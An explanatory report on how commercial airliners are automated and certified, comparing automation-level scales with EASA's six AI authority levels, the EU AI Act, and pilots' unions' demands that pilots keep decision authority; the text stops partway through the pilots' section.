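# Human Oversight and Full Automation in Commercial Aviation

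## How an airliner is flown today and how automation is graded

Computers fly a commercial airliner for most of its journey while two pilots direct and supervise them. The pilots choose the route, set targets for the computers, watch the instruments and take the controls when the computers reach their limits. Human oversight here means the pilots' power to understand what the computers are doing, correct them and overrule them. Full automation means a flight that doesn't need anyone to supervise or correct the computers.

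Airlines are far from full automation today. But manufacturers have studied flights with one pilot at the controls, and developers are working on artificial intelligence that would advise a crew or replace it. Authorities such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts aviation safety rules for the EU, therefore have to settle how much a machine may decide and whether it needs a pilot's agreement before it acts.

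### What the machines in the cockpit do

The autopilot steers the aircraft according to settings the pilot selects. To climb to 34,000 feet, the pilot dials that altitude into a panel below the windscreen and selects a climb mode. Many times a second, the autopilot compares the measured altitude with the selected one, calculates how far to raise the nose and moves the control surfaces. Other modes hold a heading, follow a radio beam down to the runway or, at airports with the right equipment, land the aircraft in fog.

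Autothrust (called autothrottle on a Boeing) controls engine power, while the autopilot moves the control surfaces. In cruise, autothrust adds or removes power to hold a chosen speed. In a climb, it usually holds the engines at climb power, and the autopilot controls the speed by raising or lowering the nose. A pilot therefore has to know which system is holding the speed at any moment, and a strip along the top of the main flight display shows the active mode of each.

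The flight management system is a computer that plans the flight using a database of routes, airports and the aircraft's performance. Before departure, the pilots enter the destination, route, weight, fuel and forecast winds. The system then calculates the path, where to begin the descent and the fuel left at each waypoint. It can send targets to the autopilot and autothrust for hours.

Flight envelope protections keep an aircraft within the speeds, angles and loads at which it stays controllable and intact. They are found on fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers relay the pilot's inputs to the control surfaces. On an Airbus in its normal state, the computers keep the wing below the angle at which it stalls, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. They also cap the bank at 67 degrees and the load at 2.5 times gravity. Airbus computers therefore already override pilots, though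 only to enforce limits that engineers set years earlier. On Boeing's 777 and 787, the controls become harder to move near the limits, but a pilot who applies enough force can exceed them. These protections depend on good sensor data. When the airspeed readings disagree, the autopilot may disconnect and some protections may stop working, which leaves the pilots flying by hand.

The two pilots divide the work by role as well as by rank. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or by setting the autopilot. The pilot monitoring checks the flight path against the plan, talks to air traffic control, reads the checklists, and speaks up or takes over if something goes wrong. The captain and the first officer usually swap roles from one flight to the next, but the captain always stays in command. Both pilots normally check any change to the automation's settings. For example, the pilot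 flying dials in a new altitude and calls it out, and the pilot monitoring confirms that it matches what the controller cleared.

### How safe a system has to be

To certify a system under the European rules for large aeroplanes, which have close counterparts in the United States, engineers list the ways it can fail, sort the resulting "failure conditions" by severity, and show that the more severe ones are correspondingly rarer.

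| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Clearly thinner safety margins or heavier workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Crew perhaps too stretched to work accurately, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
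| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The one-in-a-billion target comes from fairly rough arithmetic. When rule-makers set it, serious accidents had historically occurred about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That gives one per ten million hours for all systems together. The rule-makers assumed that an airliner has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, leaving one per billion flight hours for each.

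Nobody can confirm such a number by test flying, because a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each in the air for 3,000 hours a year, would need almost 67 years to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers calculate it instead. If a computer fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup fails equally often, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion. Under the rules, there must also be no single failure that would be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

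That multiplication doesn't work for software. Two computers running identical code share its errors and will fail at the same moment, and no one can credibly assign a failure rate to a design error. Regulators therefore look at how the developers worked, and the assurance level in the table's last column sets the rigour they demand. DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, has 26 objectives at Level D and 71 at Level A. Among other things, Level A developers must trace requirements through to the code and back, and test that each condition in a branching decision independently affects the outcome.

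### Written rules and learned models

Such tracing depends on somebody having written the rule. This is true of today's autopilots, whose control laws are equations and logic that engineers wrote, reviewed and tested. An autopilot can be very complicated and still be rule-based in this sense.

A machine-learning model instead learns its behaviour from examples. Developers might collect thousands of runway photographs with the stray objects labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. No engineer writes a line of code to distinguish a loose bolt from a shadow, so there is no such line to trace back to a requirement.

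Drogoul and Palanque (2024), in *Collaboration with Automation*, a magazine article by a EUROCONTROL safety specialist and a Toulouse computer scientist, cite a vision system for spotting debris in runway photographs. Its best accuracy was 93.81 per cent, or about one error in sixteen. It found 1,566 objects, missed 215 (about 12 per cent of those present) and raised 134 false alarms. These errors are counted per object rather than per flight hour, and designers can add other checks to compensate for a weak component. Still, as Drogoul and Palanque point out, this accuracy is poor by the standards of safety-critical equipment.

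In its concept paper on machine-learning applications, EASA says the main difficulties include the limits of human understanding of these models and the need to show that they are free of unintended behaviour. It also reports that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, which works from explicit rules and facts. So "AI" in an aviation proposal does not always mean a learned model, and the two kinds raise different problems for a certifier.

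### Ten levels, from advice to autonomy

The best-known way of grading how much an automated system may do came from underwater work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate remote vehicles and manipulator arms on the seabed, and set out ten ways for a human and a computer to divide a task. According to a human-factors text on the O'Reilly platform, Sheridan and Verplank meant to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and never intended the levels as design guidance. They built the levels by taking five verbs ("gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells") and assigning each to the human or the computer, according to *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997).

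Suppose fog closes an airliner's destination while the plane is still an hour away, and the crew needs somewhere else to land. The table applies each level of automation to this diversion, following the wording that became standard in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does | Choosing a diversion airport |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | The crew collects weather, fuel and runway data and picks an airport |
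| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every airport within range |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows Cologne; the crew sets up the diversion if it agrees |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | The aircraft turns for Cologne once a pilot presses "accept" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The aircraft turns after 60 seconds unless a pilot presses "cancel" |
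| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The aircraft turns and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | The aircraft turns; a pilot who wants the reason has to call it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | The aircraft turns; a message appears only if the software rates the change as worth reporting |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The aircraft goes to Cologne whatever the pilots do |

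Versions of the scale differ at the lower levels. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), a case study in information extraction, notes that at the lowest levels of the 1978 original, the human does the whole job up to the point where the computer carries out the decision. This fairly describes a pilot dialling an altitude into an autopilot. In the paraphrase in The Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020), the computer already recommends one option at level 3. A reference to "level 3" or "level 4" is therefore ambiguous unless it says which version it uses. The versions agree at levels 5, 6 and 7, which matter most for the question of who has a say.

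At level 5 the aircraft turns only after the pilot consents, and at level 6 it turns unless the pilot objects in time. Both levels involve the pilot, which means giving them a say, by consent or veto, before the system acts. Levels 7 to 9 only inform the pilot, which means telling them what the system has done or is doing without waiting for a decision. The system always informs the pilot at level 7, does so on request at level 8, and at level 9 does so only when the software selects something for display. At level 10 the pilot has no say and no guarantee of being informed.

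Level 6 gives the pilot less control than it seems to, because the automation acts unless the pilot objects in time. Sixty seconds is probably plenty for a pilot in a quiet cruise, but a pilot halfway through a smoke checklist may not look at the screen until the aircraft has turned. For that pilot, level 6 is in effect level 7. How much control a veto gives therefore depends on how long the countdown runs and what else the crew is doing.

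Authority, the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval, shifts from the pilot to the machine over the same part of the scale. The pilot holds it up to level 5, and the machine holds it from level 7. At level 6, the machine can act without explicit approval, but the pilot can still stop it.

Engineers also describe the human's role by its relation to a control loop. A human in the loop decides each action, as at levels 1 to 5. A human on the loop watches and can intervene, which fits level 6, and level 7 if the pilot can reverse the turn. A human out of the loop has no part in the operation, as at level 10. At levels 8 and 9, the human could be on or out of the loop, depending on whether anyone is watching and can intervene.

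Researchers use the "loop" terms differently, which causes confusion. Drogoul and Palanque call the monitoring position "over the loop". Kaber and Endsley apply "out of the loop" to anybody who supervises or monitors a process instead of controlling it directly, because they are interested in how such work affects attention. By their definition, a pilot watching the autopilot in cruise is already out of the loop.

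### Four functions, each with its own setting

A single level of automation describes an autopilot poorly. The autopilot carries out a turn without help, which suggests a level near the top of the scale, but it plays no part in choosing where to go, which suggests level 1. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this problem in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by splitting a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

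The four-function model divides the diversion into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A data link could collect weather and runway reports from every airport within range without a pilot's involvement, and software could calculate the fuel on landing and the runway length the aircraft needs at each one. Acquisition and analysis would then be highly automated. The decision could keep a low level of automation, with software suggesting Cologne and the captain choosing. The action could be highly automated, with the flight management system computing the new route and the autopilot flying it once the captain has chosen. This arrangement is hard to place at a single level on the ten-level scale, but in the four-function model its profile is high, high, low, high.

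The profile has its own weakness, because the functions affect each other. If the software uses an out-of-date closure notice and drops Stuttgart from the list of airports, a captain with full authority over the decision will choose from those that remain. Heavily automated analysis can therefore determine a decision that is nominally human, and a pilot would have to check how the list was produced to find out.

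Some experimental evidence supports treating the functions separately. Kaber and Endsley used a similar division (monitoring, generating options, selecting one, implementing it) to build ten levels of automation, and tested them on thirty university students. The students had to eliminate coloured boxes drifting towards the centre of a screen before the boxes reached it, and there were always too many to catch. They eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They eliminated fewer when they and the computer generated strategies jointly. Whether the human or the computer made the final selection made no significant difference. The number eliminated did not rise or fall steadily with the level of automation, as it should have if more automation were simply better or simply worse. However, students missed the most boxes under fully manual control.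 The result is a reason to ask which function a system automates, but students playing a ten-minute game are very different from an airline crew, so it offers little guidance on which functions to automate in a cockpit.

Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that models of this type, which are built on theories of how people process information, may not describe what operators do in complex systems. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman objects that a single line from human control to computer autonomy allows more automation only by reducing human control. He proposes two separate axes, so that a designer can aim for a lot of both. Envelope protection is arguably an example, since an Airbus pilot can pull hard on the stick to avoid a mountain and rely on the computers to prevent a stall. Shneiderman's objection seems right about design in general, but it is less useful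 to a regulator facing a particular decision, because the aircraft must either wait for the pilot's answer or act without it.

### What the model advises when the stakes are high

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens meant their model as a design procedure. The designer picks a level of automation for each function and asks how it would affect the human's workload, awareness of the situation, vigilance and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, adjusts the levels, and repeats the evaluation. They accepted high levels for acquiring and analysing information, provided that the automation is reliable. They would also let automation make low-risk decisions, but for high-risk ones they recommended that it make suggestions and a person choose, unless there is no time for a person to respond.

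This became official advice in air traffic control even before the model was published. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a National Research Council report to the US government, recommended high levels of automation in choosing decisions and actions only for tasks with relatively little uncertainty and risk. The chapter *Automation* (2003) in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard lists the same ten levels and advises that automation for riskier and more uncertain tasks should go no further than level 4, at which it suggests a preferred option.

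The three endorsements are not independent, because Wickens chaired the council's panel, Parasuraman sat on it, and the FAA cites the panel's report as its source. The FAA's sentence uses "should", while the standard's firm requirements use "shall". The standard was written for equipment the agency buys for itself, much of it for controllers on the ground, so it does not limit what an aircraft manufacturer may propose.

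Choosing a diversion airport clearly counts as a risky and uncertain decision, so the advice would let the machine do no more than suggest Cologne to the crew. On a strict reading of the ten-level scale, it would also rule out level 5, where the aircraft turns as soon as a pilot presses "accept". That seems too strict, since autopilots routinely fly routes that the captain has just approved. The four-function model avoids this problem because the limit applies only to the decision, not to the flying that follows. A crew with an hour of fuel also has time to weigh a suggestion, unlike a crew seconds from a collision.

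## The regulator's position: release authority to the machine by degrees

EASA wants to introduce AI to aviation in stages, starting with systems that help a pilot and moving later to those that could operate without one. For this purpose, Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sorts AI systems into six levels according to how much they may decide.

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper sets out what the agency expects a company to demonstrate when it seeks approval for a machine-learning system. The paper isn't law, but is meant to help developers prepare before binding rules exist.

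### Six levels of authority

EASA based its levels on the four-function model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. A system's level depends on which of those functions the AI supports or performs, and on how much authority the human keeps.

| AI level | What the system does | Human's authority | EASA's example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the acquisition and analysis of information | Full | Organising incoming information, or making predictions from it |
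| 1B, human assistance | Supports a decision | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency, which the pilot confirms or changes |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Directed decisions, automatic action | Full | Continuing an automatic landing at decision height, or going around |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decisions and action | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
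| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decisions and action | Limited, upon alerting | A fleet of drones whose operator ends one drone's flight after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decisions and action | None ("not applicable" in EASA's table) | None |

A pilot moving from 2A to 2B loses the ability to check each decision. Under "directed" automation (2A), the human can monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. Under "supervised" automation (2B), the human can still intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions and carries them out in "relative independence", while human and system keep a shared picture of the situation.

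Under "safeguarded" automation, the human oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions where safety or security requires it. The human may then regain partial or full authority, depending on what has happened and the agreed way of operating. Under "non-supervised" automation, no human takes part in the operation or can override the system.

### Where one level ends and the next begins

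A system moves from Level 1A to 1B when it starts helping the human choose a course of action. For example, software that predicts another aircraft's climb rate is at 1A, while software that offers a choice of diversion airports is at 1B. The diversion software stays at 1B even if it shows only some of the possible airports, so under EASA's definitions a captain choosing from a faulty list still has full authority.

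Issue 02 is inconsistent about the boundary between 1B and 2A, which is meant to separate advice from automatic action. In the overview, EASA writes that the human carries out every action at Level 1. It repeats this for 1B in the detailed guidance, but adds in a note that a Level 1 system may act automatically in some operations and that this does not affect its level. It also assigns Level 2A to a system that carries out a course of action the human has chosen, such as configuring the aircraft for an approach.

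A system might suggest Cologne and turn the aircraft when the pilot presses "accept". It would stay at 1B under the note because the pilot made the decision, but it would be 2A under that level's description because the system flies the turn. EASA tells applicants who are in doubt to assume the higher level, so 2A is the safer reading. The AI level helps determine which of the paper's objectives a developer has to meet.

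EASA's table also gives the pilot all the authority at 2A, which is odd given EASA's own example of a 2A system. That system decides at decision height to continue the landing without asking for approval, though the pilot can still order a go-around. EASA's definition of authority depends on not needing approval, so the system has some authority. The table makes sense only if the power to overrule a decision counts as much as the power to approve it.

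#### Fixed and changing task allocation

In practice, 2A and 2B differ mainly in whether the human and the system can redistribute their work during the flight. EASA separates the "allocation scheme", everything the system could be given to do, from the "allocation pattern", what it is doing at a particular time. A system that manages altitude might have access only to the flaps, thrust and horizontal control surfaces. In cruise it might manage only speed to hold altitude, and in the initial climb it might also control the flaps and thrust.

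The task allocation scheme is fixed at both Level 2A and Level 2B. At Level 2A the allocation pattern is also set in advance, so a pilot can learn from the manual which tasks the system will handle in each phase of flight. At Level 2B the pattern can change in real time, as the pilot and the system communicate about a shared goal and reassign tasks between them. EASA imagines a virtual co-pilot that does this in natural language.

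In one of EASA's examples, the system handles speed during a descent, using the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot handles attitude and trim. EASA's principles forbid giving the same task to both at once, but the pilot must be able to intervene in any of the system's actions. Presumably this means the pilot leaves the throttles alone until something goes wrong. Speed and attitude also affect each other, since lowering the nose makes an aircraft accelerate. Pilots already have to know whether the autopilot or the autothrust is holding the speed, and at 2B they would also have to keep track of which tasks were currently theirs.

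#### Oversight by exception

The boundary between 2B and 3A is the most important one for human oversight. At Level 2, a human must be able to intervene in every decision or action of the system and remains accountable for the operation. At 3A, the system has full authority, and the human can override it only where safety requires, typically after an alert. In EASA's examples, the human at 2B is a pilot in the cockpit, while the human at 3A is a remote operator responsible for a fleet.

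EASA considers that Levels 1 and 2 leave existing accountability arrangements unchanged, while Level 3 will need separate treatment, which it hasn't settled. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed who is responsible for a decision under advanced automation among the questions regulators should ask applicants.

Issue 02 distinguishes 3A from 3B only provisionally, by whether a human end user is in the loop at all.

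### A landing at all six levels

Suppose an airliner is descending through low cloud towards a runway with a van on it, and a learned vision system is examining camera images of the runway. At decision height, often 200 feet above the runway, the crew must go around (abandon the landing and climb away) unless they can see the runway or its lights. A typical airliner descends at about 12 feet per second at this point, so it would touch down about 16 seconds later.

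| AI level | What the system does | What the human does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | Outlines the van on a display | The pilots recognise the danger, decide to go around and fly the manoeuvre |
| 1B | Recommends a go-around | The pilot flying accepts or rejects the advice and carries out the decision |
| 2A | Starts the go-around as part of a task the pilot has assigned | The pilot checks the decision and can reverse it, or can order a go-around if the system misses the van |
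| 2B | Starts the go-around and offers to manage speed and flaps while the pilot talks to the controller | The pilot accepts this division of work or changes it, and can intervene in any action |
| 3A | Goes around and sets up another approach; raises an alert if fuel runs low | A remote supervisor responds to the alert and can override the next decision |
| 3B | Goes around and decides whether to try again or divert | Nobody takes part |

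Between levels 2B and 3A, the human goes from being involved in decisions to being informed of them. A pilot at 2B has the authority to stop whatever the system is doing at any time. At 3A, the system climbs away from the van without waiting for the supervisor's view. The supervisor may learn about this first go-around from a status display, if at all, and has a say only once the system raises an alert about fuel.

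That is the boundary on paper, but in practice informing can begin earlier, because EASA requires that the pilot be able to intervene at Level 2 but doesn't specify how much time the pilot must have. A go-around starts within a second or so of the command, so a pilot at 2A who disagrees with it will usually be reversing an action already under way, close to the ground and with the engines accelerating. If the system instead misses the van, the pilot has up to 16 seconds, less the time it takes to see the van and realise that the aircraft is not going to climb.

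### Why the level never changes in flight

The vision system might do nothing in cruise and take over the landing decision for the last minute of the flight. On an ordinary automation scale, its level would rise and fall as its role changed. EASA instead gives each AI system one permanent level, based on the most it can do. A system capable of 3A operation is classified as 3A even when it only gives advice.

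The level is fixed because engineers have to know which objectives apply before they collect data and train a model. A system that may act without supervision for one minute needs evidence covering that minute. The fixed level is a sensible basis for certification, but it doesn't show who is in control at a particular moment, so pilots need the cockpit displays for that.

EASA also tells applicants to classify a system by the high-level task it shares with the human, such as landing the aircraft, rather than by its smallest components. No pilot supervises the individual commands a computer sends to a flap motor, so that function would look like 3B if classified separately, and nearly every system would end up at the top of the scale.

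EASA assigns levels only to systems containing AI, which in Issue 02 means machine learning. A conventional autoland system can land an aircraft, and Airbus's envelope protections can override a pilot's command, but neither has an AI level because engineers wrote their rules. Both are covered by ordinary certification requirements. EASA uses the levels to decide how much extra evidence a learned system needs. They don't limit how much authority a manufacturer may give to automation in general, or guarantee that pilots always have the final say.

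### Proposed Issue 03 and oversight without a pilot

Issue 02 defines Level 3 but gives no guidance for developing it. EASA added this guidance in Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026. In its announcement, EASA (2026) described operations in which the human "may be either remotely present, or not present" and gave the industry until 12 August to comment. The draft also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and to symbolic (knowledge-based) AI. On 5 December 2026, EASA's consultation page still offered only the proposed version.

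The scheme now also has a Level 0, which EASA describes as AI that acquires and analyses information with no direct contact with a human user and no link to decision-making. The second condition would exclude software that filters the runway data behind a list of diversion airports, even if it never interacts with the pilot directly.

At Level 3, it is harder to decide who oversees the system. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes two arrangements that EASA proposes. With remote oversight, a person elsewhere intervenes when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the human overseer. According to the essay, both are meant to satisfy the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI.

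Remote oversight depends on the system detecting its own problems. If the vision system doesn't detect the van, it won't raise an alert, and the supervisor has no reason to look. Delegated oversight can address that failure, provided the overseeing system doesn't share the weakness that caused it. Suppose the vision system makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 flight hours and the overseer misses one in a thousand of those errors. If the two failures are independent, an uncorrected error occurs once in 100 million hours, which is still ten times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. If both systems rely on a camera dazzled by low sun, their failures aren't independent, and the real rate could be much higher.

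Delegated oversight also does not seem to count as *human* oversight. Engineers would design the overseer and EASA would approve it, but people exercise the same kind of advance judgement over envelope protection, and nobody calls that human oversight. Safety seems a stronger argument for delegated oversight, because a good independent monitor might catch errors that a bored human would miss.

#### Credit for accidents prevented

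Certification has traditionally focused on what happens when a system fails. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft would also give credit for a "net safety benefit". If an applicant shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the required assurance level by one step. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a set floor, and a dedicated EASA board would judge each case.

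Suppose a system prevents five accidents per billion flight hours and causes one. A failure analysis counts only the one it causes, even though the fleet has four fewer accidents overall. Requiring the most rigorous development might make the system too expensive to build, and the five accidents would continue.

For conventional software, lowering the assurance level by one step, from Level C to Level D, cuts the objectives in DO-178C from 62 to 26. Allowing a one-step reduction would also be a change of direction for EASA, which in Issue 02 ruled out any lowering of the assurance level for items within the AI part of a system until the agency had more experience.

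However, an applicant has to estimate the benefit before the system enters service, while asking permission to do less of the work that would uncover its faults. The essay mentions one possible source of evidence, "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to gather data. Such a trial could show how often the vision system would have spotted an obstacle that the crew missed, but not how crews would behave once they relied on it.

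### From guidance to law

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Among other things, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it.

Article 14 applies to airliners only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that lawmakers must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write aviation rules on AI safety components. Aviation therefore gets its own version of human oversight, and the words "take into account" give lawmakers some freedom in writing it. That freedom matters for 3B, since Article 14 refers to oversight by natural persons and a 3B operation has no such oversight.

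EASA is writing the rules in two steps. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 and set the aim of enabling AI first in the parts of aviation that Article 108 names, then in others such as aerodromes. On 10 November 2025, EASA published the first step, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, as a draft for comment. EASA describes its contents as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, intended to maintain the current level of safety.

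The first set of proposed rules covers only Levels 1 and 2, although Level 3 has draft guidance. According to the news site Unmanned Airspace, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would fit the general framework into the rules of each aviation domain. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments on the first draft had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them.

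Developers of simpler systems do not have to wait for all this. EASA says it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, requirements written for a particular design with features that the existing rules didn't anticipate.

### The first approvals

The possible consequences of a failure are probably a bigger obstacle for these early projects than the AI level. In Issue 02, EASA says it will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only where no item in the AI part of the system requires assurance level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only Level D. It will also approve only "frozen" models, which don't keep learning in service. EASA explains that it has little operating experience with its guidance, and that methods of meeting the hardest objectives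 aren't available yet.

This rules out much that the AI levels seem to permit. Failing to detect a van during an automatic landing could destroy the aircraft. If an error in the learned component could cause that, the component would need Level A, and EASA would reject the application for now. EASA's own example of 2A, the choice between landing and going around, may therefore be years from approval in an airliner if a learned model makes the choice. The virtual co-pilot at 2B has the same problem if its mistakes could be hazardous.

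The applications closest to certification are more modest. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first certifications within twelve months, for systems that warn a crew when the aircraft may run off the end of the runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. The best-documented of these is PilotEye, from the Swiss company Daedalean, which uses cameras and a neural network to spot nearby traffic. It would presumably count as 1A, since it shows the pilot the traffic and leaves the response to the pilot. According to the aviation news service AIN (2025), Daedalean was seeking approval at Level C, which is EASA's limit.

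Even this has taken longer than planned. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean hoped to have its traffic detector certified by early 2025. In October 2025, the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) described PilotEye as still undergoing certification with EASA and the FAA. No approval seems to have been announced since.

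### How other authorities divide the problem

The American and British authorities have approached AI differently. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA mainly distinguishes between "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, and "learning" AI, which continues to change. It doesn't rank systems by how much authority they take from a pilot. It also advises against personifying AI and treats it as a tool for which people remain responsible.

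EASA, by contrast, writes of teams, shared goals and virtual co-pilots. It does note in Issue 02 that AI systems have a representation of the situation rather than awareness of it, and that it uses "shared situation awareness" only for ease of reading. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, but it may affect design. A pilot who thinks of the software as a colleague might expect it to mention anything important, as a human first officer would.

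The UK Civil Aviation Authority has worked from five principles that the British government set for regulators in every industry: safety and robustness, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. These principles apply equally to baggage scanners and autopilots. They help an applicant less than EASA's levels do in working out what evidence to produce, although accountability and contestability cover issues that a scale of authority can miss.

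SESAR, the partnership that develops technology for European air traffic management, has a scale that looks more like EASA's, running from 0 (low automation) to 5 (full automation). At SESAR's level 3, the automation selects and carries out a solution while a controller supervises, which is close to EASA's Level 2. At SESAR's level 4, the automation acts alone within a defined scope and calls the controller when it reaches the limit of that scope, much as at EASA's Level 3A. The numbers are easy to confuse because a "level 3" system has a supervising human on SESAR's scale but may have none on EASA's. SESAR's scale also covers all automation, while EASA's covers only AI.

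A company that wants to sell the same product on both sides of the Atlantic has to satisfy both regulators. AIN reports that the two agencies are to validate PilotEye alongside each other. EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that it didn't expect them to copy its model unchanged, and that common terms and questions might be more useful to them.

### Why EASA proceeds by degrees

EASA arranged its levels partly to match industry's plans. Manufacturers told it that they would begin with assistance, go on to teaming and only later seek more autonomy. The systems that companies are now showing fit that account. Ryan describes ten finalists, chosen from fifty entries, at an EASA conference in September 2026. One was a cockpit system from the Spanish company Kairós that helps a crew compare options and notice uncertainty. Kairós stressed that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Others analysed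 safety reports or helped engineers with certification paperwork.

The stronger reason is the need for evidence. EASA's standard in Issue 02 is that an AI system should pose no more risk than an equivalent traditional system, which is hard to show for a learned model before it enters service. When a system only advises a pilot, its mistakes can be recorded while the pilot is there to catch them. Experience at one level then supports the case for the next, and EASA has said it will revisit its limits on critical applications as that experience grows.

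This argument has a gap at Level 3. Data from a Level 1 system shows how often its advice was right, which is useful evidence for a Level 2 version that acts on the same output. It is much weaker evidence for Level 3, where nobody corrects the system, because the record from the lower levels includes cases where a pilot stepped in early. For those cases, an engineer would have to work out what would have happened if the pilot had not intervened.

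Critics can also object that the levels measure who is entitled to decide rather than who is able to. The pilot in the landing example has full authority at 2A whether the pilot is watching the runway, talking to a controller or looking at the wrong display.

EASA partly addresses the problem of systems that outpace their pilots. Its definitions refer to a capability to monitor and intervene, so on a strict reading such a system is neither directed nor supervised and belongs at a higher level. EASA also asks applicants to involve pilots in design and testing, and to describe what happens both when the AI works and when it performs badly. In its 2026 paper, EASA says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that regulators ask whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

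But the applicant proposes the classification, based on a description of how people will use the system. An applicant who writes that an attentive pilot will cross-check every decision gets 2A. If EASA accepts that description and crews behave differently, the system will have the wrong level for its whole service life.

The error could also affect the assurance level. Safety assessments may count on the crew to notice and correct a failure, and a failure is less severe if the crew can reliably correct it. An optimistic assumption about the pilot can therefore reduce scrutiny of a system twice, through its AI level and through the severity rating of its failures. Whether such assumptions are optimistic depends on how well pilots take over from automation in practice, which EASA's levels take as given.

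## The pilots' position: two people in command of every flight

Pilots' associations oppose a gradual transfer of authority from pilots to machines. They accept AI as a source of information and advice, but they want a pilot to make the decisions and two pilots in the cockpit throughout the flight. Most of these arguments come from the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots' unions; the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), its worldwide counterpart; and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main union in the United States and Canada.

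### What pilots would let AI do

ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper from December 2025, says an AI system should offer the pilot options, "never a fixed outcome", and show how it selected them and how confident it is in them. The pilot would then choose one, or none, and start any action that follows. The pilot must also be able to override any automation that receives input from AI.

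Under these terms, software could list Cologne and two other diversion airports and give its reasons, but it couldn't turn the aircraft. This limits automation to EASA's Level 1B. A Level 2A system that starts a go-around while the pilot watches would break the rule that pilots initiate every action. Unlike Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, ECA and IFALPA make no exception for cases where a person has no time to respond.

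The associations' demands extend beyond AI. IFALPA's *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025) calls for pilots to know the status of any system that can move the control surfaces or change the thrust, and to be able to take full control. Taken literally, that would conflict with the hard limits on an Airbus, which have been in service for decades.

ECA and IFALPA want these limits mainly because AI may fail in situations its designers didn't foresee. They say it may stop answering, or invent answers without any sign that it has done so, while an experienced pilot can use intuition to improvise. Jack Netskar, then IFALPA's president, told reporters that "AI doesn't have context, AI doesn't have experience" (Claims Journal, 2023). The worry about unfamiliar situations is well founded for machine-learning models. The claim about human intuition is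 harder to assess, and ECA and IFALPA offer no measurements to support it.

### Why a second pilot makes a flight safer

A second pilot catches mistakes, such as a wrongly dialled altitude, and shares the work in an emergency. *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), by the pilots' union ALPA, adds that the two pilots learn from each other. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), also by ALPA, cites audits in which pilots managed a malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights, though that figure doesn't show how many of those malfunctions needed two people.

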